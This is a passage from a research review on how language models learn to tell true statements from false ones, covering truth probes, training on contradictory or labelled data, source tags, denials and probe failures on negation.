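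A steering test gives some evidence that the truth encoding can influence the model's answers. The researchers averaged the model's activations over true sentences and over false ones, then added three times the difference to its activations at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the right answer, even after false sentences. Because the steering direction came from labelled examples, the test doesn't show that the model could have identified the true side without labels.

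To look for the two phases in a large model, the researchers examined copies of Pythia-6.9B that were saved at different points in its training and released by the research group EleutherAI. They compared the model's predictions after true and false context. The last column of the table gives the difference in entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

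| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of a truth probe | Extra entropy after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Memorization again rises fastest early on, but the phases overlap, perhaps because training keeps introducing new facts. In Pythia, the signal builds up gradually over many layers, and the researchers did not find that normalization creates the separation. They present their mechanism as one way a truth encoding can arise, and probably not the only one.

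Progress may also be less steady than the table suggests. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of OLMo3, a family of open models, saved during pretraining. The prompt gave labeled examples of obvious truths and falsehoods, and the models then judged common misconceptions and claims that sound false but are true, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. Over the course of pretraining, the models repeatedly switched between judging whether claims were true and judging whether they sounded true, while their scores on ordinary tests stayed stable.

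On an arithmetic test in the same set, the largest model's accuracy fell from 81% to 0% and recovered to 81.7% within 40 billion tokens of a training run of several trillion. Wen and colleagues suggest that general mechanisms compete with shallow ones for a model's limited capacity, and that recent training data may decide which prevail. If so, a model could develop a truth encoding and still sometimes rely on a simpler measure of plausibility.

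### Do false statements cluster in real text?

Ravfogel and colleagues also apply the hypothesis to real text, and their evidence is the clustering of "certain-false" events in the news corpus mentioned earlier. *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the corpus, gives that label to events that are certain not to happen or not to have happened. Annotators judged this from the text alone, treating the article as the standard source.

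One of their examples describes a driver who braked but "was unable to stop in time". The event "stop" gets the label because the driver didn't stop, but the sentence may be true. If an article reported an invented battle as fact, the annotators would label the battle as certain to have happened. The label marks events that an author says didn't happen, not the author's false claims. The clustering therefore shows that such events tend to occur together, as they might in an account of a failed rescue, but it isn't evidence that false claims do.

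Even taken at face value, the clustering would be weak. After one "certain-false" event, the probability that another event in the article has the same label is 4.3%, compared with 2.1% overall. A model that tracked one earlier event would reduce entropy by about 0.0002 per prediction. If the two events always had the same label, the reduction would be 0.10, about 500 times as large. Tracking the many earlier events in a long article would help more, but the training experiments assumed that the labels agreed perfectly.

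Testing the hypothesis properly would require a large sample of web pages in which someone had fact-checked each claim. Even without such a test, the hypothesis is plausible because some websites publish far more false claims than others.

### Truthful and untruthful authors

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier account based on differences between sources. Its example contrasts the US public health agency CDC, which writes that studies suggest COVID vaccines are safe, with the conspiracy site InfoWars, which links the vaccines to cancer. A model that predicts text well must learn to imitate both. If truthful sources share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, the model can group them into what Joshi and colleagues call a *persona*. It can then infer which persona is writing a passage and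 continue accordingly.

Under this *persona hypothesis*, the model can use style as a clue. Ravfogel and colleagues removed such clues, so their model could detect an untruthful sequence only by comparing it with facts it had stored.

Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions. A probe given only Alpaca's activations on a TruthfulQA question could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer truthfully. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated topics. An automatic judge rated the TruthfulQA answers, and people rated answers to a separate set of misconceptions.

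| Fine-tuning data | Truthful on unseen TruthfulQA questions | Truthful on other misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 54.2% |
| True answers to TruthfulQA | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| False answers to TruthfulQA | 9.8% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 24.4% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO (web search questions) | 37.8% | 49.2% |

Joshi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on true answers made it more truthful even in categories of questions they had left out of training. This is surprising because learning that blood type doesn't affect personality, for example, doesn't teach a model the difference between weather and climate. Fine-tuning on a quarter of the questions worked as well as using all of them. Training on other question-answering data didn't help, so practice at answering questions can't explain the improvement. The researchers conclude that the model already had a truthful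 persona and that fine-tuning made it the default.

Part of this result could come from a simpler habit of contradicting the questioner. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, so a model with this habit would score well on unseen topics too. On the other misconceptions, the rise from 54.2% to 59.4% is well within the margin of error of about 11 points, although the fall after training on false answers is not.

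Joshi and colleagues also built a text of equations so they could control what the model learned from. They randomly assigned each operator a true meaning and a false one. If the true meaning is addition and the false one is subtraction, then 3 op 2 is 5 for a truthful author and 1 for an untruthful one. Each equation starts with a token that names its author. In one version, some authors use the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and others use it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each author is truthful about some operators and untruthful about the rest, so no group of authors is truthful throughout.

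The researchers then had the model predict authors' answers for an operator that those authors had never used in training. With consistent groups, the model predicted true answers for an author who had been truthful about the other operators, and false answers for one who had been untruthful. Without such groups, it predicted false answers even for the most truthful author, because the most similar author was wrong about the new operator. The model had seen the correct answers in both versions, but in the second they had no common feature linking them.

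When consistent groups existed, probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations before it answered. The model seems to compute both and then select the one that fits the author. This may help explain why a small amount of fine-tuning can change truthfulness so much, since it would only have to change which answer the model selects.

However, in this experiment only the researchers' coin toss made one meaning true. If we swapped the labels "true" and "false", the model's training text would be the same. The model learned that there were two groups of authors but not which group was right, just as the learner in the earlier proof could sort nights perfectly without knowing which were the burning ones. In Ravfogel and colleagues' text, a model can identify the correct attribute by its frequency, because it is by far the most common. On the web, a model might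 use frequency, style or agreement with well-established facts. Joshi and colleagues add that it might use the verdicts of fact-checking websites, in which case its concept of truth would depend on a few negative examples.

### Adding bad text and filtering it out

Researchers could measure what unmarked falsehoods contribute by training two models on the same web text, one with the false statements left in and one with them removed, and comparing how well the models recognize new falsehoods. Several experiments are similar, but none makes exactly this comparison.

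In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did something similar with toxic text. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model, on the same 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. These posts made up as much as 25% of the data. At 25%, probes were about one percentage point better on average at recognizing toxic text. The table compares the toxicity of the models' output on a scale from 0 to 100.

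| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on 4chan posts made the model more toxic before steering, but easier to correct with steering. The proposed explanation is that a model which rarely meets toxic text represents toxicity in a direction that overlaps with other concepts, so steering against it disturbs those too. However, strong steering worsened the prediction of ordinary text more in the model trained on 4chan posts. The benefit of steering began to shrink once 4chan posts exceeded 10% of the training data.

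The parallel with falsehood is imperfect because an insult is recognizable from its words, while "The capital of France is Rome" looks just like a true sentence. The treatments relied on labels or instructions. For example, the researchers found the steering directions by training probes on text that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. If the parallel holds, it suggests that unmarked falsehoods in pretraining could make later labels more effective, not that they could replace them.

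*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested filtering another kind of unwanted text, discussion of AI, out of pretraining data. It reports that this gave only marginal gains over adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI, and that these gains shrank after post-training.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a sample of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of it. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted held-out text better after training on the unfiltered sample. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled. But the filters screened for language, repetition and general quality, not factual accuracy. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on "The capital of France is Copenhagen"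 often enough would learn the wrong capital.

They argue that such text is rare, and checked this briefly by having a language model classify web documents related to exam questions. Among documents that took a side, between 92% and 94% supported the correct answer in astronomy, college biology and medical genetics, and all did in world religions. However, this sample favors their argument, because exam questions seldom concern subjects on which a misconception is more popular than the truth.

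Mohri and colleagues also derive when a filter helps. They treat a model's answer as a vote among similar training examples. Let P be the share of the vote for the right answer before filtering, and r the fraction of wrong examples that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of right ones it keeps. Filtering then lowers the loss on the right answer by

−ln(P + (1 − P)r).

Suppose a filter removes half of the wrong examples and none of the right ones, so r is 0.5. If 94% of the vote was right, the loss falls by only 0.03. If a misconception is popular and only 30% of the vote was right, the loss falls by 0.43. The filter would help most with popular misconceptions, but it could not identify those wrong examples by taking the majority view. The formula also leaves out what a model might learn from false text about recognizing falsehoods, which is the effect Ravfogel and colleagues found.

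False text can also have effects that a test of individual facts would miss. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, compared models trained on false documents with models trained on matching truthful ones. In one task, a game about capitals, the model's factual answers led to a decision. Training on truthful corrections restored the factual answers but not the decisions that depended on them.

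They found a similar gap with misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Models trained on the posts generated the claim that people had been arrested for arson even when their output no longer repeated the inflated number of arrests. When the researchers varied the number and the wording separately, the misleading wording led models to produce this claim even when the number in the training text stayed at 24. A filter that checked only the number would have let those posts through.

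## Training experiments with contradictory answers and labelled sources

The false sequences that Ravfogel and colleagues used contained random wrong answers, so no particular error was common. But people repeat many real errors. Konstantin Krestnikov (2026) tested how much this difference matters in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. He trained transformers from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a right solution and once with a wrong one, without labelling either.

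The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which gives 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus, each wrong solution contains a random slip, which might lead to 2x + 11. In the other version, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all follow one false rule. For instance, if the rule is to multiply only the first term in the bracket, 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the final answer is 2x + 5. Krestnikov calls these errors *coherent*.

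### Adding up all the wrong answers

Researchers usually test a model trained on contradictory answers by comparing the probability it gives the right answer with the probability it gives one wrong answer. This test makes the model look better than it is when errors can take many forms. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but not which error goes with which problem, and that each problem has ten possible wrong answers. The model would give the right answer a probability of about 50% and each wrong answer about 5%, so the right answer would look ten times as likely as the wrong one in the test, even though the model would answer wrongly about half the time.

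| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2x + 15 (right) | 50% |
| 2x + 11 | 5% |
| Nine other wrong answers | 5% each |

The model gives half of its probability to the right answer and splits the other half among ten wrong ones, so the right answer is ten times as likely as 2x + 11 or any other wrong answer. The model would therefore get a perfect score on a test that compares the right answer with one wrong answer at a time. But it only reproduces the frequencies in its training text, and half of the answers it generates would be wrong.

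Krestnikov's remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the program generating the errors could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)).

In the example, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. A model that had memorized the wrong answer to each problem would also score 50%, because it would give that answer half of the probability. A share above 50% therefore means that the model favors the right answer more than its frequency in the text would predict.

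The table shows the results for random errors, with an average of 12 possible wrong answers per problem.

| Parameters | Pairs in which the right answer wins | Share against the one error in the text | Share against all possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5M | 71.7% | 65.5% | 18.6% |
| 12M | 84.1% | 76.0% | 31.6% |
| 26M | 89.2% | 80.3% | 44.1% |
| 86M | 87.4% | 77.6% | 59.0% |

At 86M parameters, the model favors the right answer by only 9 points above chance. In the comparisons with a single error, the advantage is 28 or 37 points, three to four times as large.

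Some of the smaller models' probability goes to strings that never occurred in training, so their low shares don't mean that they favor errors. Krestnikov estimated this effect with models trained on a related corpus that contained no wrong solutions, where a perfect model would score 100%. The 86M model scored 99.7%, but the 3.5M model scored only 64.1%. A small preference for the truth could therefore go unnoticed in the smallest models. In a second corpus, where each text gives either a right or a wrong solution instead of both, the preference for the truth appears from 12M parameters and reaches 59.4% at 86M.

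A model can still help a user when its wrong answers split the probability among themselves. A program that always outputs the model's most probable answer will choose the right one even if its probability is only 30%, as long as no wrong answer has a higher probability. When Krestnikov had the 86M models generate solutions this way, the one trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the test problems and the one trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%.

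### One false rule instead of many slips

When the false solutions follow a coherent rule, each problem has only one wrong answer, so they aren't divided among several. The right answer's share was 43.5% at 3.5M parameters and 48.8% at 86M. The false solutions were slightly shorter than the right ones, which raises the probability a model assigns them. When both had the same length, the shares were 46.7% and 49.3%. The models had learned both systems of mathematics and showed no preference for the correct one.

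Krestnikov found the same with text from Wikipedia. He made false copies of 20,000 paragraphs by changing every "France" to "Japan", every "Paris" to "Tokyo", and so on. After training on an even mixture of originals and copies, models of all four sizes gave the original version of a new paragraph the higher probability only 46% to 49% of the time.

One exception was a false rule that added a fixed number to the first product in a calculation and left the later steps correct. This rule is as consistent as the others and also gives one wrong answer per problem, but the right answer's share was 55.6% at 86M and 62.6% at 3.5M. Krestnikov has not tested an explanation, so it is unclear which features of a false rule let it compete with the correct one.

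Earlier, he had proposed an explanation based on compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, and random errors take more space to store than a rule because the model has to memorize each one separately. If so, the more complicated a false system is, the more strongly models should reject it. Two experiments seemed to confirm this. In the first, each wrong solution used one of several false rules, picked at random. In the second, a single false rule used a table of 1 to 64 stored numbers.

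| Experiment | Comparison with one wrong answer | Share against all possible errors |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 false rule to 10 (3.5M) | Rises from 47% to 90% | Falls from 48% to 39% |
| From 1 stored number to 64 (86M) | Rises from 56% to 72% | Falls from 56% to 51% |

The apparent support came from splitting the vote, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim. He also withdrew two other claims from the first version of his paper. One was that coherent errors fall below chance, a result that was due to the length of the errors. The other was that the preference for right answers exists at every model size.

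### Errors that follow a pattern

A further experiment kept the set of possible wrong answers fixed and varied the rule for choosing among them. In one version, the last digit of one number in the problem selects an entry in a table of ten offsets, and the wrong answer is the correct product plus that offset. For 14 × 3, the digit 4 might select an offset of 7 and give 49 instead of 42. A model can learn this pattern and predict the wrong answer to a problem it has never seen. In another version, the choice depends on a formula that uses all the numbers in the problem, and the models never learned it.

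| How the corpus picks the wrong answer | Share at 474M | Share at 3.08B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By a formula the models never learned | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| By one false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| The text has no wrong answers | 97.2% | 99.0% |

The unlearned formula is as deterministic as the last-digit rule, but the model can't predict its errors any better than random ones, and the share is about the same as with random errors. When the selection depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share at 474M was 49%.

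A share of 43% doesn't show that the models came to prefer the false system, because much of the remaining probability was on errors other than the one the pattern selects. The right answer still had 65% of the probability at 474M when compared with only the pattern's wrong answer, so the models may just have been less sure of the right answer. The corpora also contained different problems, and a model that is worse at arithmetic scores lower whichever system it prefers.

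The results suggest that these models discount errors they can't predict, rather than falsehood as such, but all the controlled measurements come from one family of formal mathematics texts. Calculating the summed share also requires a complete list of possible errors, which is hardly ever available for ordinary prose. In the Wikipedia text, even paragraphs with a single replaced name had about 2,800 possible false versions, and a model trained only on true paragraphs gave the right name at most 5.6% of the total. The model's architecture may matter too. At about 415M parameters, the share against random errors was 56.8% for one architecture and 51.2%, close to chance, for another.

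### Shared myths and coordinated claims

A popular myth resembles a coherent error more than a random slip. Many people who don't know the capital of Australia say "Sydney". If they each guessed a different city instead, "Canberra" would easily be the most common answer. Because they share the same wrong answer, which answer a model learns from their text depends on how often each one appears.

Krestnikov varied these frequencies for coherent errors in his smallest model. The model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Vote splitting doesn't affect these figures, since each problem has only one false answer. Random errors had a weaker effect. With four randomly wrong solutions for every right one, the right answer made up 20% of the text, but the 86M model still gave it a 36% share.

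Coordinated misinformation can have the advantages of both repetition and consistency. Krestnikov points out that a filter which relies on errors being diverse would miss such claims. Repetition also matters when a model reads sources in its prompt instead of its training text. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but this preference could reverse when the less credible sources repeated their information.

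However, a real myth conflicts with more than its direct correction. Krestnikov's Wikipedia models learned about France only from the altered and unaltered paragraphs, and the alteration was complete. If a website names Rome as the capital of France, many other sentences still place the French president and parliament in Paris. One of Krestnikov's side experiments suggests that such links between facts help a model prefer the right answer. He added steps that check a result against another kind of problem, so that a false rule had consequences elsewhere. The smallest model then preferred the right answer in 71% of pairs, up from 47%, and the 86M model in 60%, up from 51%. He measured only pairs in this experiment, so vote splitting may account for part of the gain.

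Myths about isolated facts have few such consequences. For example, whether a politician once said a particular sentence may affect nothing else in the training text. A model then has little evidence except how often each version appears and who repeats it.

### Learning which sources to trust

*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge information in their prompts, found that models have difficulty doing so and attributes this partly to pretraining. Developers mix documents from all kinds of sources and usually remove the source labels, so a model has to tell the sources apart mainly by their style. It also rarely sees two documents on the same subject together, which makes contradictions hard to notice.

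In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can learn from a source's track record. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on text about famous people under invented names. Short definitions linked each invented name to a real person, and each began with one of two tags, which were random strings with no prior meaning.

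1. In the first stage, the training text also contained questions and answers about the people. After the first tag, the definitions fitted these answers: if "xyz" was Cleopatra, the text said that xyz was a queen. After the second tag they didn't: "abc" was supposedly Socrates, but the text said that abc had lived in the UK.
2. In the second stage, the model saw new definitions with both tags, but no questions or answers about the new names.
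3. The researchers then asked about the new names. If the model had absorbed a definition of "qwe" as Marie Curie, it should answer that qwe was a scientist.

The model answered more questions correctly about names defined under the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, so the first stage must have changed how the model learned from each source. The difference was small but consistent across 20 repetitions. It became noticeable at about a billion parameters and was greater in larger models.

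No tag marked a statement as false, so the model could work out a source's reliability only by comparing its definitions with other text. When the researchers made the tags predict correctness only 95% of the time, the model absorbed the good source's occasional wrong definitions more than the bad source's occasional right ones. A model may therefore learn a false claim more readily when it comes from a source that is usually right.

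However, when Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the person behind an invented name, the model did better on names defined under a brand-new tag than on names defined under the reliable tag. They couldn't explain this, and the order reversed when they combined the two training stages. They also regard their data as toy data and don't know for certain what causes the effect.

Slocum and colleagues found little sign of such trust in a more realistic setting. They rewrote their synthetic documents so that the false claims came from well-known institutions, invented ones or no specific source, and the model accepted the claims about equally often. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered acceptance on some tests. Acceptance depended more on whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly, which fits Krestnikov's finding that models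 don't filter out consistent falsehoods. Unlike the random tags, the institutions in these documents had no record of being right or wrong within the training text.

### Tags that separate useful text from junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used tags for a different purpose. They generated biographies of invented people and measured how much of the information a model stored. An eighth of the training text described people whose biographies each appeared 100 times. The rest was junk biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared. The model stored about a twentieth as much about the repeated people as it did when trained without the junk.

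Allen-Zhu and Li then put one special token at the start of each useful biography. The loss in storage shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and with 300 repetitions it disappeared. Without being told what the token meant, the model learned that text after it was worth remembering because the same facts came up again. The researchers suggest that web addresses such as wikipedia.org could play the same role.

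However, the junk wasn't false and didn't contradict the useful biographies. It was useless for prediction only because it was rarely repeated. When the junk instead repeated the lives of just 1,000 people, it did no harm and the model didn't need a tag. By this standard, a myth repeated on thousands of websites would look like valuable text.

Later work tried such tags on real web text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), each document began with its web domain for the first 90% of training. The last 10% left the domains out, because models trained only on tagged text do worse when the tags are missing. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the test scores of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. In the same study, quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference.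 *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that fine-grained quality scores also helped.

Tags can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used text from artificial grammars and found that tags improved performance on long prompts but not on short ones. A model that always gets a tag has less need to infer the type of text from its content, and a short prompt contains little to infer it from. A model that relied on tags to identify unreliable sources might have the same difficulty with a single untagged claim.

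These gains are in training speed and scores on general tasks. A web address doesn't indicate whether a page is correct, and a quality score may reflect how educational a page is. So the experiments show that models can use information about sources, but not that tags help them recognize false statements.

### Documents that deny their own claims

The most direct way to mark a claim as false is to say so in the document that contains it. In the formal theory, this label makes the claim a negative example, and the learner applies every such label. A language model has to learn to apply them, and the results so far suggest that it often doesn't.

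Slocum and colleagues put a general notice on each synthetic document, but it protected the model only against blatant falsehoods. They also tried stronger marks. The table compares the effects of these marks on blatant claims, such as the false law of gravity, and on more plausible ones, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane.

| Mark in the training text | Blatant claims | Plausible claims |
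|---|---|---|
| A notice that names the false parts | Less belief | Little or no change |
| A notice that the document comes from "Makebelievistan" | Less belief | Little or no change |
| A warning at the start of a chat message | Less belief | No change |
| An instruction to pretend, above a document | No belief | Less belief on one test |
| An instruction to pretend, in a chat's system prompt | No belief | No belief |

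For plausible claims, the model mostly learned the claim and not the denial, even when the denial was long and specific. On most tests, a claim's prior plausibility, measured by the probability that the untrained model gave to the false version, explained around 60% of the variation in how well the model learned the claims.

This may be because next-token training raises the probability of a false claim whether or not a warning precedes it. A model could limit the change to text that follows such warnings, but something in the training data has to favour keeping the two cases apart. Other documents that state the truth without a warning would do this. Slocum and colleagues mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, but few of these would have dealt with Roman concrete. In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, treating the two tags differently helped the model predict the answers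 to the first-stage questions.

In a small test of plain denials within that experiment, the researchers dropped the first stage and replaced the two random tags with "is" and "is not". When asked who an invented name referred to, the model showed that it had learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements. It showed no such difference on questions about the person's life, such as where they had lived. A true denial is logically equivalent to a labelled falsehood, as earlier sections assumed, but a sentence saying that qwe is not Marie Curie also places the two names side by side, and a model may learn that association more readily than the "not".

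The instruction to pretend was the only mark that worked for every claim. The researchers trained the model on chats in which a system prompt called the claims false and told the model to act as if they were true, then removed the prompt for the test. They suggest that the model learned to play a role, which left its normal answers unchanged. The prompt also contained the false claims, so the model may have copied them and had less to store. But the longer notices on documents also summarized the claims and didn't have this effect.

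Denials may also work better when they resemble ordinary text. The LessWrong forum user gabeorosan compared several framings in small fine-tuning experiments. Plainly stating that the document was false had little effect. Attributing the text to a known fiction author, or adding a credible expert who called the claim false, significantly lowered the model's belief in the claim. The post reporting these results is short and informal and gives no figures.

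### Training on corrections

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, trained models to respond to false claims with corrections, as fact-checkers usually do. They paired 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science with corrections based on fact-checks, and mixed these pairs with about 30,600 ordinary questions and answers, so that the pairs made up 5% of the mixture. The model learns to produce the correction, whereas with the denied documents it learns to produce the false claim itself.

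Across four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, average accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. The rejection rate for 200 false claims that weren't in the training data rose from 45.8% to 76.0%, so the models had learned more than a list of known falsehoods. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by half a point.

This ability transfers only partly to other subjects. Models trained only on health claims rejected 84.2% of new false claims about health, 68.5% of those about science and 61.8% of those about politics. Raza and colleagues attribute the transfer to patterns in the wording of misinformation, such as vague references to "some experts" or questions that assume a cover-up. A model that relies on such patterns could recognize a badly argued conspiracy theory and still accept "The capital of France is Rome", which has no suspicious wording.

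The rejection test contained only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. It would also have needed true claims in the same style to show that a model had become better at separating truth from falsehood. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that their method might make models refuse legitimate questions, but leave this to later work. Their 20% mixture illustrates the concern. Compared with the 10% mixture, it raised one model's rejection rate from 83.5% to 85.0%, but lowered its TruthfulQA accuracy from 57.2% to 56.8% and its general knowledge score from 57.1% to 55.2%.

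They also did not report results for a model trained only on the ordinary questions and answers, which would have shown how much the labelled falsehoods contributed. Rejection rose steadily as the share of corrections grew from 2% to 10%, which suggests that the labelled falsehoods contributed something. But a model can improve on TruthfulQA without labelled falsehoods, as Alpaca did when Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned it on true answers alone.

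## Measurements of truth inside trained models

The models that Raza and colleagues trained on corrections may have learned to react to suspicious wording instead of falsehood. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model sentences that differ only in one fact, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Egypt", and comparing its activations. A consistent difference would mean that the activations contain information separating true sentences from false ones, even if nobody trained the model to tell them apart.

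### How researchers build a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow the usual procedure:

1. They collect sentences whose truth they know, half of them true. One set has 1,594 sentences about where cities are.
2. They run each sentence through the model and record the activations at one layer, at the final full stop. By then the model has processed the whole sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the record is a vector h of 4,096 numbers.
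3. They fit a linear classifier to 70% of the sentences.
4. They score the other 30% and calculate the AUROC.

The classifier in step 3 is usually logistic. It gives each sentence the probability

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

and training adjusts the vector w and the number b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. A simpler method subtracts one average from another:

w = (mean of h over true sentences) − (mean of h over false sentences).

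In both cases, w·h serves as the sentence's score, and researchers call w a *truth direction*.

The test in step 4 has to use new sentences because, with 4,096 coordinates and only 1,116 training sentences, a linear classifier can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones. An AUROC near 0 means the probe ranks false sentences above true ones, so the activations still contain the information but the probe's scores are reversed.

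### What pretraining supplies and what the labels supply

The probe might in principle create the separation itself. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* checked this by replacing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers and fitting four types of probe to its activations on sentences about animals. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, whereas all four reached 1.0 with the pretrained weights.

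The separation therefore comes from training, and this model learned by predicting text, without truth labels. The separation also doesn't depend on post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) fitted probes to a base version of the same model and applied them to its post-trained versions. On six sets of statements, these probes worked about as well as probes fitted to the post-trained versions.

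A probe that correctly judges statements about new cities must rely on what the model has learned about them, because a label marking "Paris is in France" as true contains no information about where Dortmund is. But the labels, which include negative examples, do determine which of the many differences between activations the probe uses, and which side of that difference it treats as true.

None of these experiments used a large model pretrained only on true text. Ravfogel and colleagues' fully trained model needed some false sequences to develop a truth encoding. The probes show that a model can separate many true statements from false ones without systematic truth labels, but they don't show that it could do so after reading only truths.

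### Why a probe can fail on "not"

The choice of labelled sentences also affects what the probe measures. Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. The second is 2 if the sentence pairs a country with its capital and −2 if it doesn't, and the word "not" has no effect on it.

A researcher fits a probe to the first two sentences in the table by taking the difference of the means, which is (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). A second probe, fitted to all four sentences, has the direction (2, 0).

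| Sentence | True? | Activation | Score from the first probe | Score from the second probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Rome is the capital of France | No | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Rome is not the capital of France | Yes | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | No | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The first probe separates true from false affirmative sentences perfectly, but on negated sentences it scores every false one above every true one, an AUROC of 0. In its training data, a sentence was true whenever the names belonged together, so the data could not separate truth from a matching pair of names. Adding more affirmative sentences wouldn't help, no matter how many were labeled "false".

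The failure also depends on the size of the coordinates. If the second coordinate were 0.5 or −0.5, the same method would give the direction (2, 1). The true negated sentence would then score 1.5 and the false one −1.5, so the method would rank them correctly.

### Early findings and later corrections

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe, a small neural network, to separate true from false statements using a language model's activations. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that such probes fail on negated versions of the same statements.

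*Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes this failure more to the model than to the probe. It fitted probes to affirmative statements on six topics and tested them on the negated versions.

| Model | Topics with an AUROC above 0.5 on negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
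| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

More capable models did better, and the type of probe hardly mattered for them. But any result above chance counted as a success, and the probes used only one layer of each model, so a poor choice of layer could explain some of the failures.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that a linear classifier is enough to separate true statements from false ones, and that truth directions carry over to other topics and sentence structures. Their evidence came from factual statements at particular layers. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed an explanation for the trouble with negation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) summarizes their proposal as a two-dimensional space for truth, in which one direction depends on whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. The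 example with two coordinates is a simplified version of this idea.

Poulis and colleagues repeated the measurement at every layer of a 32-layer model. A probe fitted to affirmative sentences about cities was nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, its AUROC was about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, but it did well from the middle layers on. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction explained about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In later layers, the general direction explained more.

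Their two-dimensional space therefore seems to be a stage in the model's processing. Early layers may represent the association between "Paris" and "France" before later layers process the "not". A researcher who tested only affirmative sentences at layer 4 would find a probe that seemed to detect truth almost perfectly but relied largely on something other than truth.

### Counting and arithmetic

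Locating a city requires only recall. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that a model can't judge without working something out.

| Task | Example | Where a truth direction appears |
|---|---|---|
| One fact, with or without "not" | The city of Paris is not in Australia | Early to middle layers |
| Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle layers |
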